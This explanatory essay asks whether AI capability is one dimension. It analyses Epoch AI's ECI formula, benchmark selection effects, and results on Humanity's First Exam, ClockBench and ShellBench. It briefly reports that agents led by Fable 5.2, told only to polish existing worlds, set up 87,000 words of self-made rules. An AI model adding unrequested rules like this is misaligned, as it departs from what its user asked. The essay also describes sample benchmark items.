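# Uneven AI capabilities and the case against a single capability dimension

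## What would it mean for AI to have one capability dimension?

An AI model's capabilities are the kinds of task it can do and how well it can do them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do a very wide range of tasks, but they do some much better than others. For example, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted.

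This unevenness could mean that AI models differ mainly in one underlying quantity, general capability, with some scatter around it. It could also mean that there are several capabilities, which developers can raise separately, and that a single number blending them is misleading. The difference matters for predicting what a new model will do. If models differ mainly in general capability, good results in mathematics are evidence that a model will also do well in programming or law, even on tasks that nobody has tried yet. Otherwise, someone has to test each domain.

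### Benchmarks and capability

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. FrontierMath, for example, consists of very hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs in real software for the model to fix. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. The score is meant to indicate the model's capability, which is how well it would do on the much larger set of tasks that the benchmark represents.

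A model's benchmark score may not reflect its capability, for technical reasons. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that models of different ability can all score 0% on a benchmark that is too hard for them, or 100% on one that is too easy. Where each question has four options, guessing alone earns about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. Results also depend on the software that testers use to give a model tools and instructions.

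Benchmark designers often keep to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) therefore tested AI models on the ordinary work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a later round of tests on six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

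People still want a single number, mainly because benchmarks stop being useful. According to Epoch AI, AI models tend to saturate a benchmark (score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them) within one to three years, so one test can hardly track progress from the models of 2023 to those of 2026. The combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), avoids this problem by using many benchmarks, old and new, to give each model one score. Analysts can then draw a trend and extend it. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Among models without that feature, the highest score rose by 6 points a year. Another acceleration could be an early sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

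### The single-factor model

Behind the ECI stands the single-factor model: the hypothesis that one number per AI model, with a difficulty and a slope per benchmark, accounts for its scores apart from noise. (The word "model" does double duty here. The single-factor model is a statistical formula, and AI models are the things it describes.) Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the formula from item response theory, a method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams:

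score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

The score is the fraction of the marks that the formula predicts one AI model will get on one benchmark. C is the AI model's capability, which is the same on every benchmark, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the same for every AI model. When C equals D, the exponential is 1 and the predicted score is one half, so D is the capability at which an AI model should get half marks. The score follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 1 as C rises above D and 0 as C falls below D.

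The slope, a, sets how steep the curve is around its midpoint. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep curve, because an AI model that can do one of them can do nearly all. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallower curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

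| ECI score of the AI model | Predicted score on WeirdML | Predicted score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To go from 20% to 80%, an AI model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Nobody can observe C, D or a directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from a grid of 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks in which 1,324 cells, about a fifth, held a score. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and real scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models that share no benchmark can still be placed on the same scale, because other models have scores on both sets of benchmarks and so link them. To keep these links reliable, the team left out every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

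The fit doesn't determine the zero point or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every C and every D changes no prediction, because only the difference between them enters the formula. Doubling every C and D while halving every slope changes no prediction either. Someone therefore has to choose the values of two points, as Celsius did for the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, differences between ECI scores are meaningful but ratios are not. Treating ten points as the same gain anywhere on the scale depends on the choice of this particular curve.

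By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a newer way of fitting the index that gives each AI model a range of plausible values instead of a single best estimate. The published score is now the average of that range. The change moved scores by only about one point on average for AI models stronger than GPT-4, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They report a record score of 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached in November 2026, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, a somewhat larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. For the two benchmarks in the table, the formula would predict that Fable 5.2 scores about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI.

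The new method also allows direct comparisons. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. This estimate is based on a single capability dimension, so it accounts for uncertainty about where each AI model falls on that dimension but not about whether one dimension can adequately describe capability.

The procedure will return a C for every AI model whatever the data look like, just as one can compute an average of any set of numbers. So the existence of the ECI is not evidence that capability has one dimension. Ho and colleagues themselves write that a single number "of course" does not cleanly capture capability, and that they assumed it for simplicity, to see whether the simplest version would be informative. Evidence on whether capability has one dimension could come from how far, and in what way, real scores depart from the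 predicted ones.

### What one dimension rules out and what it leaves open

The formula is easier to test after a rearrangement. Take the odds of success, score / (1 − score), and then the logarithm of the odds:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = a(C − D)

If two AI models with capabilities C₁ and C₂ take the same benchmark, their log-odds differ by a(C₁ − C₂), which doesn't depend on the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's current fit allows only positive slopes (a > 0), so the AI model with the larger C should score higher on every benchmark, whatever its subject. Under the single-factor model, only noise can change the order of two AI models from one benchmark to another.

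That exception needs care because noise can be large. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, two equally capable AI models that each pass about half can easily score five points apart by luck. Near 0% or 100%, the curve is so flat that almost any order could arise by chance. A reversal counts against the single dimension when it is larger than chance would explain, and it is stronger evidence if it recurs on other benchmarks of the same kind.

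If one dimension were enough, the residuals, which are the gaps between actual and predicted scores, would look like random scatter, with no recurring pattern by subject or developer. Ho and colleagues found some patterns. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, the predicted score was too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which requires AI models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. That assessment seems right, since they picked these exceptions out of a fit that mostly works. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But the sample runs from Claude 2 to GPT-5, so part of that success must come from distinguishing old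 AI models from new ones, which is easy.

The third prohibition concerns training. In the formula, training can change only one thing about an AI model, C, and a higher C raises the predicted score on every benchmark. If a developer trains an AI model on mathematics and its mathematics scores go up, its scores on legal questions and chart reading should also go up, by amounts that depend on the slopes and difficulties of those benchmarks. If only the mathematics scores rose, that would be hard to reconcile with a single dimension. However, an unchanged score is evidence against a single dimension only if the benchmark had room to show a gain, because the curve is nearly flat at both ends. With a slope of 0.21, five extra ECI points raise an AI model's score from 50% to 74% if the model starts level with the benchmark's difficulty, but only from about 0.5% to 1.5% if it starts 25 points below.

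The single-factor model does not restrict which tasks are hard, and its formula does not include human opinion about difficulty. Epoch AI notes in its guide to the index that it infers each difficulty from the results of AI models rather than setting it by hand. If every AI model did worse at reading a wall clock than at olympiad problems, the fit would give clock-reading the higher D. The data might then agree with the formula perfectly, even though the resulting order of difficulty could look absurd to people.

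If AI had a single capability dimension, raw scores on different benchmarks could still improve at different speeds. In the table above, the WeirdML score rises by 20 percentage points between ECI 140 and ECI 150 and the ARC-AGI score rises by 47, although only one quantity has changed. The weaker AI model scores higher on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, while the stronger one scores higher on ARC-AGI. Different rates of improvement in raw scores are therefore poor evidence of two capabilities.

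### "Jagged" intelligence and the kinds of unevenness

Long before language models, researchers noticed that machines can do well at tasks people find hard and struggle with tasks people find easy. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation, whereas low-level perception, which people manage without effort, took a great deal, a contrast that became known as Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea from Moravec to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which did well on complex language tasks but could not do simple arithmetic reliably.

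The word "jagged" came into use to describe AI capabilities through a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues of how AI affects knowledge workers' productivity. They described a "jagged frontier" between the tasks AI could take over and those it could not, because the boundary did not match people's sense of which tasks were difficult. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used "jagged intelligence" to describe language models that solved complex mathematics problems but stumbled over very easy ones. The term has stayed in use through several generations of AI models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 came out, the management scholar Ethan Mollick called it "jagged AGI" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the breadth of human ability).

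Morris and colleagues define jaggedness more strictly. They start from a capability profile, which lists an AI model's level of performance by domain or skill, and compare it with the profile of a human population. Jaggedness is the difference between the two patterns of peaks and valleys. An AI model with the same pattern as people counts as smooth, even if it performs far better or far worse than they do in every domain. This definition compares AI models with people and does not establish whether the models differ from one another along one dimension or several.

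In looser use, "jagged" covers at least four things that bear on the question in different ways.

Human-relative unevenness means that AI models in general do well on some tasks that people find hard and badly on some that people find easy. Morris and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about two standard deviations above the average human contestant on AIME, a mathematics competition, and one standard deviation below the human average on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Of the four observations, this is the oldest and the one that the single-factor model can account for just by giving the puzzles a high D.

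Between-model unevenness means that one AI model beats another in one domain and loses to it in a second. Epoch AI's scores for single domains can show this. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a general ECI of 160. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra holds the record in mathematics, with 170, but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. The order of the two models changes between domains, which the formula rules out. But three points is a small margin. The 90% interval that Epoch AI gives for the general score of the earlier Claude Fable 5 extends about three points either way, and a score for one domain rests on fewer benchmarks. A single reversal like this could be noise, so ruling noise out would take a persistent pattern across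 many pairs of models.

Uneven progress means performance rises at different speeds in different domains. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the ARC-AGI score rose by 1.5 human standard deviations from Gemini 2.5 Pro to its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, while the AIME score rose by only 0.3. Part of the reason is surely that the older model already scored 13.2 out of 15 on AIME, which left little room for improvement.

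An AI model is inconsistent if it passes a task on one attempt and fails it, or a close variant, on another. For example, it might multiply two long numbers correctly in the morning and get them wrong in the afternoon. In the single-factor model, this is noise. Benchmark totals tend to hide it, because an AI model that scores 50% could be passing the same half of the tasks every time or passing every task half the time.

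## Which hard tasks do models pass, and which simple ones do they fail?

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer checked every step of the proof. In the same month Google DeepMind published results for 18 AI models on questions such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and none of the models got everything right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which describes this test, lists Alpöge's work among the recent advances that make such mistakes look odd.

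Other examples also contrast mathematics with vision. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and won gold. The best AI result the year before was 28 points, which earned silver. The same report puts the best model score on a test of reading clocks with hands at about 50%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark that goes well beyond Olympiad mathematics. The same model scores 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark of intuitive reasoning about images and videos, according to Scale Labs, the benchmarking arm of the data company Scale AI.

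Part of the contrast comes from how people count successes. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, and software can check it, so failed attempts take time but don't spoil the result. Someone who asks a chatbot to count mugs usually accepts the first answer. Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks hide this difference. Testers normally report the share of tasks a model solves on a single try, or the share it solves at least once in several tries. Neither figure measures how often a model fails at a task it has already solved.

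### Humanity's First Exam

The DeepMind team started with posts on X and Reddit that showed newly released models making elementary mistakes. They used these posts, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams to put together 500 trial questions, which they sorted into 23 skills, such as counting objects, basic arithmetic and following formatting instructions. They then wrote new questions that could not have been in any model's training data, and kept 321 of them.

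To qualify, a question had to involve a single skill. The team also had to judge it easy to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. Finally, the team ran the question four times on each of five models from the spring of 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and at least one of the 20 answers had to be wrong.

The finished benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) explains that each family has an original question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. In one family, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The team keeps 432 of the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

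Each model answered every question six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, and given four attempts they solved every family at least once. Under the strictest measure, "family pass⁴", a model passes a family only if it answers all four of its questions correctly in all four attempts, 16 correct answers in total. The top five passed 85.8% of families on average. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 passed 18.6%, although it solved about 99% at least once.

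A model passes a family only if all 16 of its answers are correct, which is a demanding standard. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of its single answers right. If its errors fell at random across the questions, it would pass only about 70% of the families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It actually passed 92.4%, so its errors must cluster. These figures imply that a family it failed contained four or five wrong answers on average, whereas random errors would usually leave just one. Most of Astra's errors therefore come from a small set of elementary questions that it gets wrong roughly three times in ten.

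The model may lack the ability to answer those questions, or it may have the ability and use it inconsistently. Kelly and colleagues treat success at least once as the model's capability ceiling, which suggests inconsistency. That would be reasonable for a long proof, because nobody finds one by luck, but it is less convincing for counting. If a model can tell only that there are three, four or five mugs and guesses among those numbers, it has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four attempts, so it will usually get credit for a question it can't answer. The near-perfect "at least once" scores therefore probably overstate what the models can do, and some of what looks like inconsistency is weak perception plus guessing.

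People aren't perfectly consistent either. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered correctly on each original question, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best AI models scored higher on single attempts. We can't call 85.8% a shortfall without knowing what share of families a typical person would get right 16 times out of 16, which could be well below 100%. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people simple completion problems twice, such as what happens to soup on a stove. Their accuracy on the two attempts had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. People who got a problem wrong once were much more likely to get it wrong again, so human errors cluster too.

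The ranking on this benchmark also differs from the ranking by general capability. Claude Fable 5.2, which set the ECI record in November 2026, passed 73.7% of the families, almost 19 points less than GPT-6.2 Astra. With 136 families, that difference is too large to be due to chance, but the way the team chose questions may have contributed. Its panel contained two Claude models, two Gemini models and only one OpenAI model, so questions that Anthropic's or Google's models fail had more chances to be included than questions that OpenAI's models fail.

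### Trouble with seeing

The remaining failures are mostly visual. Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of all wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the two largest groups of wrong answers were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). The benchmark includes an image in 316 of its 544 questions, but even allowing for that, the figures imply that a question with an image produced about twice as many wrong answers as a question in text alone.

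Kelly and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer helped far less with visual perception questions like these than with text and symbolic tasks. This is probably because the model reasons in words. If it has misjudged which mug the steam is coming from, it can reason for a long time from that mistake.

Results on clocks fit this explanation. ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025, tests whether models can read analogue clocks. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, it has 180 clocks in 36 designs, with Roman or Arabic numerals and various orientations. The model has to decide whether a clock shows a possible time and, if it does, read it. Further questions involve adding or subtracting time, turning one hand by a given angle, and converting to another time zone. In the first round, five people read 89.1% of the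 clocks correctly, while the best of 11 AI models read 13.3% correctly.

On a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, models that reasoned at length did worse than closely related models that didn't. The "Instruct" version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% and the "Thinking" version 14.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, against 11.1% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The versions may differ in training too, so these scores don't prove that reasoning does harm, but it clearly didn't make up for poor visual perception. One hypothesis from ClockBench is that reading a clock requires reasoning in visual space rather than in text.

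The blog post *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* traces the errors to three separate causes. One is that models read a pointer almost perfectly if its tip reaches the labels around the dial, but their accuracy collapses if the tip stops short, because they have to extend the line outward and often get the direction wrong. They therefore read the short hour hand less accurately than the minute hand. The post predicts similar trouble with speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges. This kind of error is a failure of ability. It will recur whenever the pointer is too short, and asking the model again is unlikely to help much. The weakness is still compatible with a single capability dimension if all AI models share it.

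### Which gaps close

Models may soon improve at a task they fail. Their clock-reading, for example, improved a great deal within a year of ClockBench's launch. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) gives GPT-5.4's result from Stanford's April 2026 report, and *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the best score a year after the launch.

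| Time | Best AI score on ClockBench | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.3% | The Decoder |
| After the release of Gemini 3 Pro | 39.4% | ClockBench |
| April 2026 | 50.6% | Agarwal |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | Illingworth |

Stanford HAI's report also gives the April figure as 50.1%. The higher figure, 50.6%, is probably right, because every AI score on ClockBench's own leaderboard corresponds to a whole number of clocks out of 180. Reading 91 clocks correctly gives 50.6%, but no whole number gives 50.1%. The human score is between 89% and 91% in all these sources. If Illingworth's figure is right, AI models closed about 70% of the original gap with people in twelve months.

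The cause of the improvement is less clear. Models may have become better at seeing in general. But ClockBench made this weakness famous, and developers can train models specifically on clocks. *It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi, 2026), for example, is about improving how vision-language models (models that take both images and text) read clocks and reason about the position of the hands. If developers closed the gap mainly with special training, a model that reads clocks well could still have trouble with pressure gauges. Testing the same models on clocks and on unfamiliar dials would help separate the two explanations.

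ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles from the previous section, is another case where the gap closed. The Decoder counts it among the benchmarks designed to be easy for humans and hard for AI. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on the third version, ARC-AGI-3. The same may be happening with Humanity's First Exam. At least one model from the spring of 2026 got each of the original questions wrong, but by November the best models were answering nearly all of them correctly on a single try. The exact size of that improvement can't be measured, because a spring model may have failed a question on only one of its four attempts.

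Models have much more room to improve on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark about images and videos. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 55.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6%. The margin of error is about four points either way, so Argon's lead over Astra could be chance. The leaderboard lists no human scores, so these figures show how hard the benchmark is for AI, not how AI compares with people. Still, a model can get a nearly perfect score on a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics and miss almost half the questions on this one. Despite its weak visual intuition, Astra can operate computers, and OpenAI reports that it scores 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark.

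### How common are simple failures?

Benchmarks like Humanity's First Exam can't show which hard tasks models pass and which simple ones they fail, because their makers selected questions that models got wrong. The exam excluded any question that the five models on DeepMind's panel answered correctly in all of their 20 attempts in total. If models have a 5% chance of getting a question wrong on each attempt, the panel has about a 64% chance of making at least one mistake on it, compared with about 2% if the chance per attempt is 0.1%. The selection therefore removes nearly all the questions that models answer reliably and keeps most of those on which they sometimes fail.

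The scores alone don't show how common such failures are, because that depends on how many candidate questions the team tried. The same 321 questions could have come from 400 candidates, which would mean that elementary failures are very common, or from 40,000, which would mean that they are rare and the team was good at finding them. At least three of the four raters also had to answer each original question correctly, which makes the gap between people and AI larger than it would be on a random sample of everyday questions.

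Other benchmarks have the same problem. Scale Labs explains that each of the 758 pairs of prompts and images in VISTA, one of its visual reasoning tests, had to challenge at least one prominent model. Selection affects hard tests too. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed graduate-level questions to that benchmark, and the organisers rejected any that a leading AI model could answer. When the benchmark came out in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%, partly because of how the organisers had chosen the questions. Someone who had collected only graduate-level questions that AI could answer would have got the opposite impression of the same models.

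Selection also makes later progress look faster than it is. Some questions get into an exam because a model happened to answer them wrongly, though it would answer them correctly if asked again. Scores would then rise a little on the next test even if no model had improved. This effect can't explain the rise from 13.3% to 66.7% on ClockBench, where Safar made a fixed set of clocks. It matters more for Humanity's Last Exam, where one error in 20 could get a question in.

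DeepMind is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, Rojas reports, in a competition with $50,000 in prizes that is open until December 15. The winning entries are expected to shape future versions of the exam. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses before users do. But if the organisers keep replacing solved questions with new failures, the exam will keep showing a gap even if such failures become rare.

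A fairer estimate needs tasks that weren't chosen for being hard for AI, and ShellBench comes closer to that. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes its 100 tasks, which its makers modelled on more than 10 million real interactions with AI agents (models that can use software to carry out a task). The tasks include reconciling expenses, answering long email threads and booking venues. The best of 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5%.

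So models often fail everyday chores even when nobody chose the chores for that reason. The individual steps may still be easy for AI. Rojas points out that small error rates add up over many steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 97.7% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the chore, it would succeed about 63% of the time. ShellBench also makes its tasks messy, with outdated records in the files and sometimes malicious instructions planted among them, so its results are better evidence about long, messy work than about simple tasks like counting mugs.

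### From simple errors to poor judgment

Ethan Mollick, who called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", thinks simple errors are no longer the main problem. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Mollick considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that definition, which leaves out physical work and dealing with people. The model still falls well behind people in some parts of many tasks, but the gaps are now mostly in taste and judgment, so they are harder to describe than a wrong answer.

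Mollick came to this view by giving the model large, open-ended projects. It turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games on the first try, apparently with no public instructions to follow. It produced a business plan that would have impressed Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, had it come from a team of MBA students. It also recreated a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a page for each of 35 major works.

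The literature course shows what Mollick means by a failure of taste. Fable 5.2's first version was accurate but joyless, with fifteen weeks of web pages and tests. After a complaint, the model produced a childish game in which visitors had to ring bells. It also wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. Mollick is unsure whether such cases reflect weaknesses of the AI, differences in taste, or unclear instructions.

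Another of Mollick's experiments suggests that the model has trouble stopping at the right point. *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Fable 5.2 led a group of AI agents that built 328 virtual 3D worlds in two days. The quality varied and many of the ideas overlapped, so Mollick told the model to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones. A few days later, he found that the agents had set up a bureaucracy to do the polishing, with 87,000 words of rules.

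These are one person's impressions, and this time the selection favors the model. Mollick began by asking it for the most impressive thing it could make, and gave it projects that would show its range. The education researcher Stephen Downes finds the demonstrations convincing, but notes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) that the model was too expensive for him to try them himself. Nobody scored the projects blind or compared them with what human experts produced from the same instructions.

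Humanity's First Exam shows that models still make simple errors. Fable 5.2 made at least one mistake in about a quarter of the families. But Mollick would have had little chance to see such errors, because his projects mostly called for writing and code rather than careful looking, and for the literature course the model had other AI agents check its work against the sources. Someone who uses AI this way could go weeks without seeing it miscount mugs, but still have to tell it that its website was boring.

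Errors of judgment are also harder to put into a benchmark. A question about how many mugs are in a picture has one correct answer, so testers can grade thousands of responses automatically and developers can train on similar questions, but there is no answer key for whether a poetry course is enjoyable. Testers can instead give models complete pieces of paid work, where scores are much lower than on coding benchmarks. The best model on Scale Labs' Remote Labor Index, which covers remote work with real economic value, is Claude Opus 5.5, with a score of about 21%. The earlier Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of software engineering tasks.

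## Does a profile unlike the human one contradict a single dimension?

The best AI models beat nearly everyone at mathematics but misread clocks that most people can read. This is a difference between AI models and people, whereas the single-factor model describes how AI models differ from one another. The contrast therefore doesn't show that AI has at least two capabilities, one for mathematics and one for seeing.

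### An invented exam and clock test

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI models and people take a written exam and a clock-reading test. For AI models, the exam has a difficulty of 130 on the ECI scale and the clock test 155, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should then score 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × (150 − 130))), or 88%, on the exam and 38% on the clock test. An earlier model with a capability of 140 should score 73% and 18%.

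The same formula can run backwards, from a score to the capability that would produce it:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

| Test-taker (invented) | Exam | Clock test | Capability implied by the exam | Capability implied by the clock test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI model | 73% | 18% | 140 | 140 |
| Newer AI model | 88% | 38% | 150 | 150 |
| Person | 20% | 90% | 116 | 177 |

One number per model accounts for all four AI scores and ranks the two models correctly on both tests. This holds even though the newer model looks uneven, doing very well on an exam that most people would fail and misreading most of the clocks.

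No single value on this scale fits both of the person's results. The exam result implies a capability of about 116, far below both AI models, and the clock result implies about 177, far above them. Minimising the squared errors gives a capability of about 169, at which the predicted exam score is 98%. The person's actual score was 20%.

People and AI models could still each have a single dimension without sharing the same one. Suppose a second person scores 40% on the exam and 96% on the clocks. The log-odds of this person's score are higher than the first person's by about the same amount on both tests, as a single dimension requires. But on a scale fitted to people, with the same slope, the clock test would be about 36 points easier than the exam, whereas for AI models it is 25 points harder.

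Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against ranking minds on one scale. In their view, general intelligence means achieving many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and any way of weighting all of these into one number is arbitrary. For any formula that produced a score, another formula about as plausible would produce a very different score.

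In the example, the argument against a single dimension holds for people and machines. The newer AI model beats the person if the exam counts for more than 43% of the total, and the person wins if it counts for less. The scores don't determine which weighting is correct. But the newer model beats the earlier one under every weighting, because it does better on both tests. The argument is therefore much stronger against a scale that covers people and machines than against one that covers only AI models. The example doesn't show whether real AI models can be ranked this consistently.

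### Do people and AI models find the same tasks hard?

The example assumes that people and AI models would rank tasks differently by difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 AI models to each of six sets of questions, including school science and competition mathematics. From these answers alone, they estimated how hard each question was for AI, using a version of the single-factor formula in which every question has the same slope. They then compared these estimates with indicators of the questions' difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of steps in the solution.

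Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for AI on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH, which has harder competition problems. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on MATH. Yet the AI order of difficulty also held for AI models that weren't used to estimate it. The accuracy of models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. As in the invented example, questions that are hard for one AI model tend to be hard for others, but difficulty for AI doesn't closely match the human measures.

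The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because grade levels and solution lengths are only rough measures of how hard people find a question. Kordi and colleagues had no results from people who answered the same questions. The questions within one set also tend to be fairly similar, which usually lowers correlations.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that the errors of people and AI systems do correlate, given a good measure of difficulty. They cite work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where AI models do worse on the items that people find harder, and the finding that AI models fail more often at tasks that take people longer.

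Both groups may be right, because they compare different things. Adding digits to a sum makes it harder for both people and AI models, but we can't infer from this whether sums are harder than clock tasks. Within every kind of task, the same changes could make the task harder for both, even if the kinds that are hard for people were entirely different from the kinds that are hard for AI models.

Romero and colleagues therefore want several scales instead of one, each for a capability such as reasoning or attention. They start from existing ratings of how much of each capability a question demands, and try to tie each level to the share of the world's population that would answer correctly. Each step up the original scales was supposed to mean that a tenth as many people would succeed. The team checked this against published human results on school tests and other exams, using language models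 to estimate how the world's population would have done.

The steps were very uneven. On the volume scale, which reflects how long a task takes, moving up one level meant about 32 times fewer successes. On the knowledge scale it meant about five times fewer, and on the comprehension scale it made almost no difference. The same level on two of these scales could therefore represent very different human achievements.

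The language models' estimates are also a weak point. When the team asked the models to estimate a whole sample's results from a subgroup's, they were off by three or four percentage points on one set of reasoning questions, but by 12 to 16 points on an international test of school mathematics and science. The team excluded all questions with visual material, so the new scales don't cover the tasks on which people and AI seem to differ most, such as reading clocks.

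### Can capability have few factors and still be jagged?

The ADeLe Team, which developed those ratings, argues that it is inconsistent to call AI models jagged and also accept the finding of some studies that one, two or three factors account for most of the differences between models' scores. In effect, the team asks where the unevenness comes from if AI has only a few underlying capabilities.

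The studies use factor analysis and similar methods, which look for a small number of hidden quantities that explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Factor analysis of a large set of AI models like the two in the invented example would find one factor, because models that did better on the exam would also do better on the clocks. People would still call those models jagged. So finding a single factor is consistent with jaggedness if "jagged" means uneven relative to humans, as it did when the word came into use.

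The team has a better case if "jagged" means that models differ in their relative strengths. With a single factor, one AI model could beat another in mathematics and lose to it in law only by chance. But two or three factors would be enough to allow many different profiles.

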